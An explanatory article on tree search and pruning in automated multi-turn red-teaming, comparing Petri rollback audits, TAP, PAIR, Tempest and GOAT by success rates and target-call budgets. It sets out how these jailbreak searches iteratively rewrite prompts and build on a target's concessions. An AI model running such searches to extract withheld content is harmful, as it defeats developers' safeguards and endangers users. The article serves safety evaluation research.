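# Tree search and pruning in automated multi-turn red-teaming of language models

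## What is being searched when one model tests another over many turns?

Automated red-teaming tests a language model by having another model, instead of a person, write the test messages. It aims to find conversations in which the model under test behaves badly, such as by encouraging a user's delusion or helping with something it should refuse. The practice dates from 2022, when Perez and colleagues had one model generate test prompts and used a classifier to flag the replies that failed. Many tests now run over a whole conversation, because much of the behaviour that worries developers tends to appear only after several turns.

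A multi-turn test has three roles. The *target* is the model under test. The *attacker* is the model that writes the user's side of the conversation. In audits, which look for misbehaviour in general and not only harmful content that slips past a refusal, it is usually called the *auditor*. The *judge* is a model or classifier that scores the target's replies for the failure being sought. In a typical turn, the attacker reads the conversation so far and writes a message, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and a rule determines what happens next. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule flow control. It splits five published attacks into interchangeable components and gives flow control four options: advance to the next turn, retry the current message in other words, go back to an earlier turn, or stop. Tree search is a family of flow-control rules that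 determine which conversations are continued, while the attacker still writes the messages.

### A conversation as a decision process

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, describe this loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making a sequence of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, describe audits the same way. A Markov decision process has four main parts.

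- The **state** is the conversation so far, together with whatever set it up, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the first user message).
- The **action** is the next user turn, which the attacker writes.
- The **transition** is the target's reply, which turns the old state into a longer one.
- The **reward** is the judge's score.

Chance enters with the transition. A language model writes a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The probability of a whole reply *a* to a message *u* after a history *s* is therefore a product over its tokens:

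P(a | s, u) = ∏ᵢ P(tokenᵢ | s, u, the tokens before i)

The target model can refuse a message on one attempt and comply on the next, even when the message and the conversation history are the same. The attacker controls its own messages but not the target's replies.

"Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state. This holds here almost by definition, because the state contains the whole conversation history. A chat model with no separate memory responds only to the text it receives, so a tester can save a conversation at turn five and continue it from there as many times as the budget allows. Each saved conversation is a *node*, and the nodes form a tree, with the opening set-up at its root and a branch wherever the tester tried more than one continuation.

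The two papers define the reward differently. Jao and Lampinen give every node a score between 0 and 1 for one named behaviour, such as sycophancy. Belaire and colleagues take the probability that a safety classifier assigns to the label "unsafe" for the target's reply and subtract the same measure for the attacker's own message, so the attacker gains most when an innocuous message draws a harmful answer. They also note that the problem is hard because the reward is sparse and comes late. A conversation may score nothing for nine turns before the target fails on the tenth, and a search that uses only current scores has little to guide it until then. Jao and Lampinen address this with a learned estimate of where a conversation is heading.

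The methods also differ in how they define success. Belaire and colleagues train their attacker to maximise expected harm over the conversation. Audits like Jao and Lampinen's report the *peak score*, the highest judge score anywhere in the search. A single bad reply can make this score high, however many other branches are harmless. The peak score is therefore useful for finding failures, but it is a poor measure of how often ordinary users will encounter them.

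### How fast the tree grows

Suppose the attacker considers three candidate messages at each turn and the target answers each of them once. There are three conversations after one turn, nine after two, and 3^10 = 59,049 after ten. Building the whole tree would take 88,572 *target calls* (requests to the target for a reply), because every candidate message at every turn needs a reply. A single ten-turn conversation takes ten target calls.

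That count assumes the target gives only one reply to each message. If the tester samples two replies every time, each node has six children instead of three, and the number of ten-turn paths rises to 6^10, or about 60 million. With three candidates and one reply each, a thirty-turn conversation has roughly 206 trillion possible paths. The figure of three candidates is also arbitrary, since the attacker could write any message. Belaire and colleagues treat the possible states and actions as unlimited.

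Real budgets are far smaller than these numbers. In their main experiment, Jao and Lampinen allow 96 target calls per audit, with two candidate messages from each live conversation and a limit of twelve turns. Exploring that whole tree would produce 4,096 paths and need 8,190 calls, so the audit covers just over one per cent of the tree. Every method leaves nearly all of the tree unexplored, and methods differ in which small part they explore.

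### Four ways to spend the calls

The simplest choice is a single conversation, in which the attacker adapts to each reply and continues to the *turn limit* (T), the maximum number of turns allowed. If the target takes a firm stance at turn two, the attacker has to work with that stance for the remaining turns.

*Independent restarts* repeat this, each time with a new conversation that begins from the same starting point and uses nothing learned in earlier ones. With a turn limit of ten, 40 target calls allow four complete conversations, and an unlucky early reply in one does not affect the other three. But the tester cannot return to a good position either. If the third conversation reaches a promising point at turn six and then makes no further progress, the fourth still starts from the beginning. Because the target's replies are random, even sending the same six messages might not lead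 back to that point.

With rollback, the attacker follows one conversation at a time but may return to an earlier turn and continue differently. Suppose it reaches turn ten without success and returns to the end of turn six. Retrying the last four turns takes four calls rather than ten. With the same 40 calls, the tester gets the original conversation and seven alternative endings, with two calls left over. However, all eight endings share the same first six turns, so they can't fix a problem that began in turn three.

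The fourth way continues several conversations at once. The number of branches that survive each round is the *width* (w), and the number of continuations tried from each is the number of *candidates per branch* (k). After every turn the search scores the w × k new conversations, keeps the best w and drops the others. Dropping a branch is called *pruning*, and it also removes everything that could have grown from that branch. A width of two with two candidates per branch takes four calls a turn, so ten turns again take 40 if both branches start from the opening set-up. As with restarts, the tester ends up with four full-length conversations, but these four result from selection at every turn. They may also share much of their history. If both survivors at turn five descend from the same parent, all later conversations share that parent's history, and the search can no longer reach a failure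 that lay in one of the branches it cut.

Working systems mix these types. Zhang and colleagues' flow control, for example, includes retries and restarts as well as rollback. Still, the types help distinguish reusing part of a conversation from reusing what the attacker learned there, which are easy to confuse. Restarts do neither, while rollback can do both.

### Petri, an auditor with rollback

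In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source auditing tool. "Parallel" refers to scenarios. A researcher writes seed instructions, each a short plain-language description of a situation to test, and Petri runs an audit for every seed at the same time. Within each audit, the auditor pursues one line of conversation at a time.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how such an audit works. The auditor receives the seed, plans a scenario, and writes a system message and an opening user message for the target. It may also declare tools and make up their results, so no real code runs. The target receives only this material, not the seed or the plan. The auditor and target then alternate turns until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

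Rollback is on by default. When the auditor uses it, the target's conversation returns to an earlier checkpoint, but the auditor keeps its full memory, including the abandoned branch. In the decision-process terms above, the target is back in an old state, but the auditor's next message now depends on more than that state. A second attempt from the checkpoint is therefore not independent of the first. This dependence should help when the auditor infers the right lesson from the first attempt and may hurt when it infers the wrong one.

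Meridian Labs illustrates this with a seed about sycophancy. The auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to another state. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll back the conversation and describe the trip more mildly to test whether the target's caution depended on the wording.

Petri's judge reads the transcript only after the audit ends, scoring it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions. Some of these concern the quality of the audit itself, such as whether the scenario was realistic. During the audit, the auditor decides whether to continue or go back based on its own reading of the conversation, without any judge scores. Jao and Lampinen therefore class Petri as depth-first search with rollback, since it follows one branch and turns to another only when the auditor abandons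 the first.

Rollback also complicates scoring because the judge reads all the branches in one flattened timeline, with the branch points marked. In Meridian Labs' sample judgement for the manic-episode seed, the target loses marks for helping with the trip despite warning signs in the original user message. But if the auditor rolled back past that message before the target helped, the message was not in the target's context. The judge should score each branch only on the messages the target received there, but a judge that reads the whole tree can mistakenly count messages from other branches.

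Petri's first pilot covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds and ran each one once with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target. This design covers many scenarios but tries each only twice, so it gives little idea of what ten more attempts at the same seed would have found. The update also added a realism filter, which checks each auditor message and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the target receives them. This prunes some branches without using a target call.

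According to the news site Signal and Syntax, Anthropic announced a third version of Petri on 7 May 2026 and said it was transferring development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Anthropic reports using Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and says the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. An add-on called Dish lets the auditor test a target inside a real coding-agent program, and Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* confirms that rollback still works there.

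By October 2026, Jao and Lampinen had called Petri the "de facto standard" for audits of this kind. Their work comes from Anthropic, which developed Petri, and its fellows programme, so their judgement is only partly independent, but use outside Anthropic supports it. Wide use doesn't show that the audits are thorough, however. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) observe that current automated auditors often produce unrealistic investigations, and cite a benchmark on which production auditing systems largely failed against targets that the benchmark's makers had hardened to resist them.

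### Failures that depend on the path

Backtracking and branching make sense only if the earlier turns affect the outcome. A *path-dependent failure* is one that appears only after certain earlier turns and not when the last request is made in a new conversation.

Suppose a user opens twenty new conversations by telling the target that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the target corrects the claim every time. In another conversation, the user first spends six turns praising the target for being open-minded and not pedantic, then makes the claim in the same words. If the target agrees in nine of twenty continuations from that point, the failure depends on the path. If it had also agreed in nine of the twenty new conversations, the flattery would have made no difference, and a tester could have found the failure by sending one message a few times. Testers need to compare rates because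 a single agreement after flattery might have occurred by chance without it. The last message must also make sense on its own, so "So you agree with me?" would not work for this comparison.

Zhang and colleagues explain why such failures should exist. Early turns can set up a benign context and lead the target to accept part of a framing before the real request arrives, and many safety mechanisms work best when a single message shows the full intent. History can also protect the target. Belaire and colleagues argue that tests which leave out the earlier conversation often overstate an attacker's success, because the target could have used that context to defend itself. A longer conversation is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, and a search has to find the particular histories that weaken the target among many that have no effect or make it more resistant.

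Restarts can also find path-dependent failures, since each restart is a full conversation and an attacker that happens to try flattery in one of them can use it for six turns. The advantage of branching is that a tester who reaches a history that weakens the target can keep it and try several continuations, instead of discarding it and hoping to reach another. But those branches also share the history's defects, which a fresh start avoids. Which method works better depends on how the failures are distributed over the tree.

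A fair test has to allow each method the same number of model calls, since any method will find more failures if it can make more calls. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of published attacks changed substantially once they fixed such things as the number of turns and retries, so part of the apparent advantage of some attacks came from making more calls. Tree search should therefore be tested on whether branching finds more path-dependent failures than starting new, independent conversations with the same number of calls.

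## How does Tree of Attacks with Pruning search, and is its tree a conversation?

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is an early and still common tree search for red-teaming. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues introduced it in *Tree of Attacks* (2023) and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. TAP looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give information its developers trained it to withhold. The tester only needs to be able to send the model prompts and read its replies. *PIPETTE* (2026) uses TAP to check whether defensively trained AI agents can resist attacks that were not part of that training.

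*Multi-Turn Attacks*, a Microsoft guide to the company's PyRIT red-teaming toolkit, describes TAP as a search through "a tree of adversarial prompts", which is accurate for the original algorithm. The tree can grow ten levels deep, but each conversation with the target is at most one message and one reply. The guide also lists TAP among the attacks that send the target several turns and adapt as the conversation unfolds, which the original algorithm does not do.

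### PAIR, a single chain of rewrites

TAP extends PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). PAIR's attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer to decide whether it is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and revises the prompt. The attacker keeps all its earlier attempts in context, but the target receives only the newest prompt and answers it "without context or history".

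One run of PAIR is therefore a chain of rewrites, and a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between a few long chains and many short ones. Chao and colleagues tried chains of up to twelve steps. Jailbreaks were most likely at the first or second step, and further steps added less and less. In chains of more than 50 steps, the success rate fell because the attacker kept repeating itself. They settled on 30 chains of three steps each, or at most 90 calls to the target. This is close to independent restarts, since no chain uses results from the others.

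### One round of TAP

TAP lets each chain split into branches and drops some of them. Mehrotra and colleagues set the number of candidates per branch (k) to 4, the width (w) to 10 and the maximum depth to 10 rounds in their main experiments. A second model, the evaluator, is both the topic filter and the judge. Each round has four steps.

1. For every live node, the attacker reads that node's history and writes four new prompts.
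2. The evaluator reads the new prompts and deletes any that no longer ask for the information the tester is after. The target has not received them yet, so they cost no target calls.
3. The target answers each remaining prompt, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise the prompt, reply and score join that node's history.
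4. If more than ten nodes remain, the search keeps the ten with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

Suppose the tester wants the target to state that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The attacker writes four prompts, and the evaluator deletes one because it asks for the largest city instead. The target corrects the claim in two of its replies and hedges in the third, so the evaluator scores them 1, 1 and 4. All three nodes survive, even the two that scored 1, because the tree's maximum width is ten. In the next round, the attacker writes four new versions of each prompt. When it rewrites the prompt that scored 4, it sees that prompt, the hedged reply and the score, but nothing from the other two branches.

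PAIR is the special case with one candidate per branch and no pruning of either kind. Mehrotra and colleagues report two problems with it. When many PAIR chains start from the same instructions, many of their first prompts use nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker's prompts were also off-topic, and each off-topic prompt made the next more likely to be off-topic. Branching is meant to reduce the repetition by generating later candidates from different histories, and the topic filter removes off-topic prompts.

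### Ten rewrites are not ten turns

In TAP's pseudocode, the attacker receives the node's whole history, but the target receives only the node's prompt. In the decision process described earlier, this means the target is in its opening state at every query, and only the attacker's state grows. A node at depth ten is a single message that the attacker has rewritten over ten rounds, and the target answers it as the first message of a new conversation.

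Petri's auditor can roll the target back to a chosen checkpoint, whereas TAP in effect rolls it back to the beginning after every message. TAP's attacker keeps the history of attempts along its own branch and uses it to write the next prompt, but the target receives that prompt with no earlier conversation.

TAP cannot find a path-dependent failure, because its target never has any earlier turns. In the earlier example of flattery followed by a false claim, the attacker could put all the flattery into one message, but the target would not have written the six friendly replies that came before the claim. A TAP result is easy to check, though, because the tester can resend the message in new conversations and count how often it works, with no history to rebuild.

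Each node is also a complete attempt, unlike the nodes in most tree searches. Mehrotra and colleagues note that Tree of Thoughts, in which a language model solves a problem by exploring several lines of reasoning, suits tasks that break down into intermediate steps, and that writing a jailbreak prompt doesn't break down this way. The turns of a multi-turn conversation are such steps. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes TAP as beam search over prompts, meaning that it keeps a fixed number of the best candidates after each round. Applying the same rule to whole conversations produces a different search, because the target then keeps the conversation history too.

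### A ceiling of 340 calls and a mean of 22.5

The largest number of target calls TAP can make follows from its settings. The first round starts from one node and produces four prompts. All four can survive, so the second round produces up to 16. From then on at most ten nodes survive each round, and each produces four prompts, for up to 40 calls in each of the remaining eight rounds:

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340

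Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser bound of w × k × depth = 400, because they count the first two rounds as full.

The reported averages are far lower. On a set of 50 harmful requests, TAP averaged 22.5 target calls on GPT-4 Turbo, 28.8 on GPT-4 and 16.2 on GPT-4o, with success rates of 84%, 90% and 94%. Early stopping explains much of the gap, because a search that succeeds in its second round does not make the remaining 320 calls.

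But early stopping can't be the whole explanation. On GPT-4 Turbo, 42 of the 50 searches succeeded and eight failed. The mean over all 50 was 22.5 calls, so the eight failures averaged at most about 135 of the 340 calls allowed, even if every successful search used only one. The evidence from Llama-2 is clearer because 48 of the 50 searches failed, so success didn't end them early. Those 48 averaged at most about 69 calls, a fifth of the limit.

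Off-topic pruning explains the rest. If the evaluator deletes more than half of the candidates, each round makes fewer than half of the possible calls, and the next round has fewer nodes to grow from. A search can also run out of nodes if every candidate in a round is off-topic.

Other versions of TAP have very different limits on calls to the target. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack* defaults to a width of 3, two candidates per branch and five rounds, which allows at most 30 calls. *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.tap*, from a separate red-teaming library called PandaGuard, cuts the candidates to the width both before and after it queries the target. With Mehrotra and colleagues' settings, it could make at most 4 + 9 × 10 = 94 calls. A result for "TAP" therefore means little without the settings and the version of the code.

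### The comparison with PAIR

Published query counts for PAIR and TAP also differ in which searches they include. Chao and colleagues report an average of 23.7 calls for PAIR on GPT-4, counting only the 48% of requests on which it succeeded. Each failure used all 90 calls, so the average over all requests would be about 58. Mehrotra and colleagues include failures in their averages, which makes them a better estimate of how many calls a new set of requests would take.

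On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR (84% of requests against 44%) and used fewer calls on average (22.5 against 47.1). However, TAP was allowed more calls per request. Its limit was 340, while PAIR's limit in this experiment was apparently 60, since PAIR failed on every request against Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60.0 calls. The difference matters most for targets that are hard to jailbreak. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP's mean of 116.2 calls was nearly double PAIR's apparent limit.

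TAP's measured advantage over PAIR also depends on the judge. GPT-4 judged the replies for these success rates, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that it wrongly labelled 13% of unsuccessful replies as jailbreaks. When they labelled the GPT-4 Turbo replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, TAP's lead shrank from 40 percentage points to 18.

### What the ablation changed

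Mehrotra and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time, to separate the effects of branching and pruning. PAIR has neither part, so its result on the same target serves as the case with both removed.

| Method, on GPT-4 Turbo | Candidates per branch | Off-topic pruning | Success rate | Mean target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 4 | Yes | 84% | 22.5 |
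| TAP without off-topic pruning | 4 | No | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching, repeated 40 times | 1 | Yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 1 | No | 44% | 47.1 |

Removing the topic filter more than doubled the number of calls, which is the clearest result in the table. This makes sense because the target then has to answer prompts that could not have succeeded. The success rate also fell, but only by six requests out of 50, which could be chance. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts crowded out useful ones. The search still keeps only ten nodes per round, so if more than ten candidates are off-topic, they could take every place if the judge scores a harmless but full answer slightly higher than a refusal.

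Removing branching had a much larger effect on success. A search with one candidate per branch makes few calls, so Mehrotra and colleagues repeated it 40 times for each request and counted the request as a success if any repeat succeeded. This search succeeded on 24 requests, compared with 42 for the search with branching, and made more calls on average. They conclude that branching is crucial. The gap of 18 requests is too large to be chance, and 40 repeats seem like a generous number of independent restarts.

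### Forty repeats, 33 calls

Each repeat could run for ten rounds and make up to ten calls to the target, so 40 repeats could make up to 400. The mean was 33.1 calls, less than one per repeat, so many of the repeats must have ended without sending the target anything.

The 26 failed requests each needed the full 40 repeats, though the easier requests may have used fewer if the experiment stopped at the first successful repeat. Even if every successful request took only one call, the failed ones averaged at most 63 calls, or about 1.6 per repeat.

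This happens because the topic filter deletes any node whose prompt is off-topic, and the pseudocode has no step that writes a replacement. A branch with four candidates continues as long as one of them is on-topic, but a chain with one candidate per step ends at the first off-topic prompt. An off-topic rate of 55% would fit Mehrotra and colleagues' remark that most prompts were off-topic, and it would produce about 0.8 calls per chain, close to the reported figure. At that rate, 22 of the 40 chains would end before reaching the target, whereas full TAP's four opening candidates would all be off-topic only 9% of the time.

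If every candidate is off-topic, PandaGuard's code instead keeps some and sends them to the target, so a chain always continues. Under that rule, 40 failed repeats of ten rounds would have made at least 400 calls. The reported mean therefore fits the pseudocode, in which a chain can end early.

In this experiment, giving each branch four candidates thus let the search explore several rewrites of a promising prompt and made the topic filter less likely to end the search. The ablation removed both benefits at once. A fairer set of restarts would have the attacker replace each off-topic prompt until one passed the filter, which requires no target calls, and then continue the chain. None of the four methods in the table does this. PAIR's chains do continue, but PAIR has no filter, so it uses many of its target calls on off-topic prompts.

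How much the early endings hurt the results is unclear. If 55% of prompts were off-topic, more than half of the 33 calls went to first drafts, which the attacker wrote without any feedback from the target. That may have mattered little, because Chao and colleagues found most of PAIR's successes in the first two steps. The repeats also used more calls on average than full TAP did. Still, the 36-point gap can't be attributed to branching alone, and later evidence counts against branching. In *Red-TTT* (2026), independent sampling beat both PAIR and TAP when each method was allowed 120 calls.

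### Pruning by score hardly began

The ablation also doesn't test the step that matters most for tree search in general, keeping the highest-scoring branches. The version "without off-topic pruning" still cuts the tree to its ten highest-scoring nodes, and the version without branching never has more than one node to choose from. Testing this step would require comparing keeping the ten best nodes with keeping ten random ones.

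Pruning by score would have made no difference in many searches, because TAP drops low-scoring nodes only when more than ten nodes remain in a round. This can first happen in the second round, after at least three calls in the first round and eleven in the second, so a search that succeeds within 14 calls has never pruned by score. TAP's mean was below 14 calls on two targets, the open model Vicuna (11.8) and Gemini Pro (12.4). On GPT-4 Turbo, an off-topic rate of 55% would delay the first such pruning until about the fourth round, after roughly 21 calls, which is close to the mean length of a whole search. Most of TAP's reported successes probably owe more to the topic filter and the attacker's rewriting than to choosing between good and bad branches.

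TAP's success rate depends heavily on the attacker model. Morasso and colleagues reran TAP on the same 50 requests with a newer target, GPT-OSS 120B, three candidates per branch, and the same width and depth. They varied only the attacker, testing five models. The success rate ranged from 41% with Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a small model, to 94% with Kimi K2.5, and the mean number of calls fell from 69 to 30 because stronger attackers succeeded sooner. Larger attackers did not always do better, since the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 reached 89% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 only 58%. The 53-point range between attackers is wider than the 36-point difference that Mehrotra and colleagues attribute to branching.

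## How does beam search branch the conversation itself?

Tempest is a beam search over conversations. Unlike in TAP, the target answers each message with that branch's earlier turns in context, so the search can in principle find path-dependent failures. *Siege* (Zhou, 2025), a workshop paper, introduced the method under that name, and a longer conference paper renamed it Tempest. Both versions look for jailbreaks, limit each conversation to five turns and take their goals from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests.

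### One turn of Tempest

Every live conversation advances by one turn before any advances by two. Each turn has four steps.

1. For every live conversation, the attacker reads the history and writes several different next messages.
2. The target answers each message, so one conversation becomes several longer ones.
3. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 for partial compliance, meaning how much of the forbidden request it fulfils. A refusal or a safe answer scores 0. A reply that scores 10 is a full jailbreak and ends its branch as a success.
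4. The search adds the new score to the branch's running total and keeps the branches with the highest totals.

If γₜ is the score of the reply at turn *t*, a branch that has reached turn *n* has the total

Γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ

Zhou's idea is that small concessions accumulate. When a reply scores above 0, the attacker identifies what the target has conceded and builds the next message on it. The workshop version drops branches whose replies stay at 0 or score very low, while the conference version keeps a fixed number of branches.

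Tempest's branches also share information, so when an approach works in one branch, the attacker can reuse it in the others. Comparing Tempest with independent restarts therefore measures the combined effect of reusing conversations and reusing lessons. A tester could also share lessons between restarts by giving the attacker notes on its earlier conversations.

Zochi, an AI research agent built by the company Intology, did most of this research. Zhou's acknowledgements credit it with the hypothesis, the experiments and the writing. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, people supplied only the general topic of new jailbreaking methods. They later checked the code and results, made the figures, corrected minor errors and answered the peer reviewers. Intology was about to offer Zochi to the public, so it had a commercial interest in the paper's success.

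### How a summed score can drop the wrong branch

Beam search is common in text generation, where a running sum is the natural way to rank branches. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is a sum, and the branch with the highest total is the most probable sentence. Tempest's total doesn't correspond to a probability in this way. An attack succeeds if any single reply scores 10, so the search needs one high-scoring reply, but ranking by the sum favors steady partial compliance. Since all live branches have the same number of turns, ranking them by total is the same as ranking them by average score.

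Suppose the tester again wants the target to state that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The search keeps up to two branches and tries two messages from each. The attacker begins with two openings, A and B. The target hedges in reply to A, which scores 4, and corrects the claim in reply to B, which scores 0. The search keeps both branches because the limit is two. After the second turn, there are four conversations.

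| Conversation | First reply | Second reply | Total | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| A2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| B1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | No |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

In B1, the target has moved from a flat correction to near-agreement, and one more message might have drawn a reply that scored 10. The search drops B1 because its total is one point too low. If the target keeps hedging in A1 and A2 at 3 points a turn, each finishes its five turns with a total of 16 and no success. Ranking by the latest score would have kept B1. The workshop version's rule could have dropped B sooner, when its first reply scored 0.

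The sum is still useful because judges make mistakes, and one wrong score affects a total over several turns less than it affects the latest score alone. If early concessions do make later ones more likely, a branch with a history of them may also be more promising than one with a sudden jump. A wider beam would have kept B1 too, so the problem matters most when few branches survive. Tempest's success rates can't show how often the sum discards a conversation that was about to fail, because the search doesn't continue discarded branches.

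### Tempest against ten restarts

Zhou's main comparison is with GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), which Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024). GOAT's attacker holds one conversation with the target. Before each message, it records observations about the last reply and chooses what to try next. A separate judge scores the replies only after the conversation ends. Pavlova and colleagues run ten independent conversations for each goal and count the goal as a success if any of them produces an unsafe reply.

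On GPT-4, Tempest succeeded on 97% of goals and used an average of 48.2 calls. GOAT succeeded on 87.9% in ten attempts, which Zhou counts as 60 calls. Tempest therefore appears to succeed more often with fewer calls.

However, the two call counts measure different things. Tempest's is an average per successful attack, while GOAT's is the full budget for completing all ten conversations, at six calls each. A tester who needs only one successful attack per goal would judge each conversation when it ended and stop after the first success.

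Zhou's own figures give a limit on what that would cost. GOAT's first conversation succeeds on 46.6% of goals, and those goals need at most six calls. Charging the full 60 for all the others gives

0.466 × 6 + 0.534 × 60 = 34.8 calls

This is already well below Tempest's 48.2, and it is too high, because it charges ten conversations even for goals that fall on the second. The ten-attempt success rate gives a tighter limit. GOAT fails on 12.1% of goals, which cost 60 calls each. Another 41.3% fall somewhere between the second conversation and the tenth. When attempts are independent, the first success is more likely to come on the second attempt than on the third, more likely on the third than on the fourth, and so on. The average for these goals is therefore no later than the sixth attempt, or 36 calls:

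0.466 × 6 + 0.413 × 36 + 0.121 × 60 = 24.9 calls

So restarts would average about half as many calls as Tempest on GPT-4. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two targets, using Tempest's call counts from the workshop version.

| Target | Tempest success | Tempest mean calls | GOAT, one conversation | GOAT, ten conversations | GOAT mean calls if it stops at first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
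| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 44.4 | 55.7% | 91.6% | At most 21.3 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 48.2 | 46.6% | 87.9% | At most 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 51.8 | 55.0% | 91.0% | At most 21.7 |

Stopping early reduces the number of calls GOAT makes but doesn't raise its success rate, which is still nine points below Tempest's on GPT-4. At their average rates, Tempest would make 4,820 calls over 100 goals and GOAT at most 2,490. With the other 2,330 calls, GOAT could run about 32 more conversations on each of the twelve goals it failed to reach. Some of those goals might remain out of reach however many conversations GOAT ran, and neither paper tests this.

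### Checking the call counts and the baseline

Leaving out Tempest's failures makes little difference, because only three of the 100 searches failed on GPT-4. If each of those three had used 200 calls, the overall mean would rise only to about 53. Tempest's count may also overstate the calls needed by a tester who wants only one success per goal. The workshop paper describes a search that continues until every branch has succeeded or been pruned, or until it reaches the turn limit. If the experiments worked that way, some of the 48.2 calls came after the first success.

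The 48.2 figure is itself a larger uncertainty, because the workshop version gives 84.2 calls for the same 97% on GPT-4. The first two digits are swapped, so one figure is probably a typo. Zhou claims the method used fewer queries than the baselines, which is true of 48.2 but not of 84.2, so the later figure, 48.2, seems more likely to be right. At 84.2 calls, Tempest would have used more calls than ten GOAT conversations, even if none of them stopped early.

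Zhou also slightly overcounts GOAT's calls by assuming six requests per conversation. Pavlova and colleagues allowed at most five, which lowers the upper limit on GPT-4 from 24.9 calls to 20.8.

Zhou's baseline success rates for GOAT probably come from Pavlova and colleagues' own experiments, not a new run. Pavlova and colleagues report 88% in ten attempts on GPT-4 Turbo, which matches Zhou's 87.9% after rounding. The conference version of *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2025) reports 91% on Llama 3.1 70B, which also matches. The one-attempt rate of 46.6% is harder to check because the 2024 version shows one-attempt rates only in a chart.

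If Zhou did copy these figures, the two methods had different attackers and different judges. Pavlova and colleagues used an unnamed model trained to be helpful regardless of safety. Zhou describes the attacker in similar terms but cites Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. In the TAP experiments, changing only the attacker moved the success rate by up to 53 points, so a nine-point gap between Tempest and GOAT is weak evidence that branching helps. The gap is probably too large to be chance alone, but the attackers or the judges could easily explain it.

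### From one branch to five

A comparison within Tempest avoids that problem because it uses the same attacker and judge. Against GPT-4, Tempest succeeded on 41% of goals with one branch and 97% with five. Zhou takes this as evidence that exploring several lines of attack at once is the key to the method.

But adding branches also increases the number of calls to the target. One branch with a five-turn limit can make at most five calls, about a tenth of the 48.2 that the full search averages. With one branch, Tempest did no better than a single GOAT conversation, which succeeded on 46.6% of goals, so its attacker has no obvious advantage without branching.

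Repetition alone could produce much of the increase. If every goal had a 41% chance of falling in each conversation, five independent conversations would succeed on

1 − 0.59⁵ = 93%

of goals, with at most 25 target calls. The real figure would be lower because some goals are much harder than others. The same formula predicts 99.8% for ten GOAT conversations, and GOAT reached 87.9%. A proper control would run one-branch conversations, with the same attacker and judge, until they had used as many calls as the full search. That would be about ten conversations per goal. If they succeeded on 85% of goals, branching and sharing would deserve credit for twelve of the 56 points between one branch and five.

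The five-turn limit also matters because restarting a conversation takes few calls. Pavlova and colleagues chose it so that conversations would fit in the 4,096-token context window of their smallest target, Llama 2 7B. With so few turns, returning to a promising position saves at most four calls over starting again, whereas returning to turn 25 of a thirty-turn audit saves 25. Pavlova and colleagues acknowledge that short limits can also stop a conversation that was slowly heading towards a failure. These experiments are therefore a weak test of branching's main advantage.

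### The December 2025 replication

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran Tempest against ten newer models, most of them far larger than Llama 3.1 70B. The largest have about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Young tested each model on the same 100 JailbreakBench goals, with a limit of five turns, and stopped each search at its first success. The study made 97,501 model calls, 31,208 of them to the targets, and cost about $2,400.

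| Target | Success rate | Mean target calls per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

Young concludes that Tempest remains effective and that a model's size doesn't predict its resistance. The attack succeeded on every goal against both the smallest target, with 12 billion parameters, and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3.

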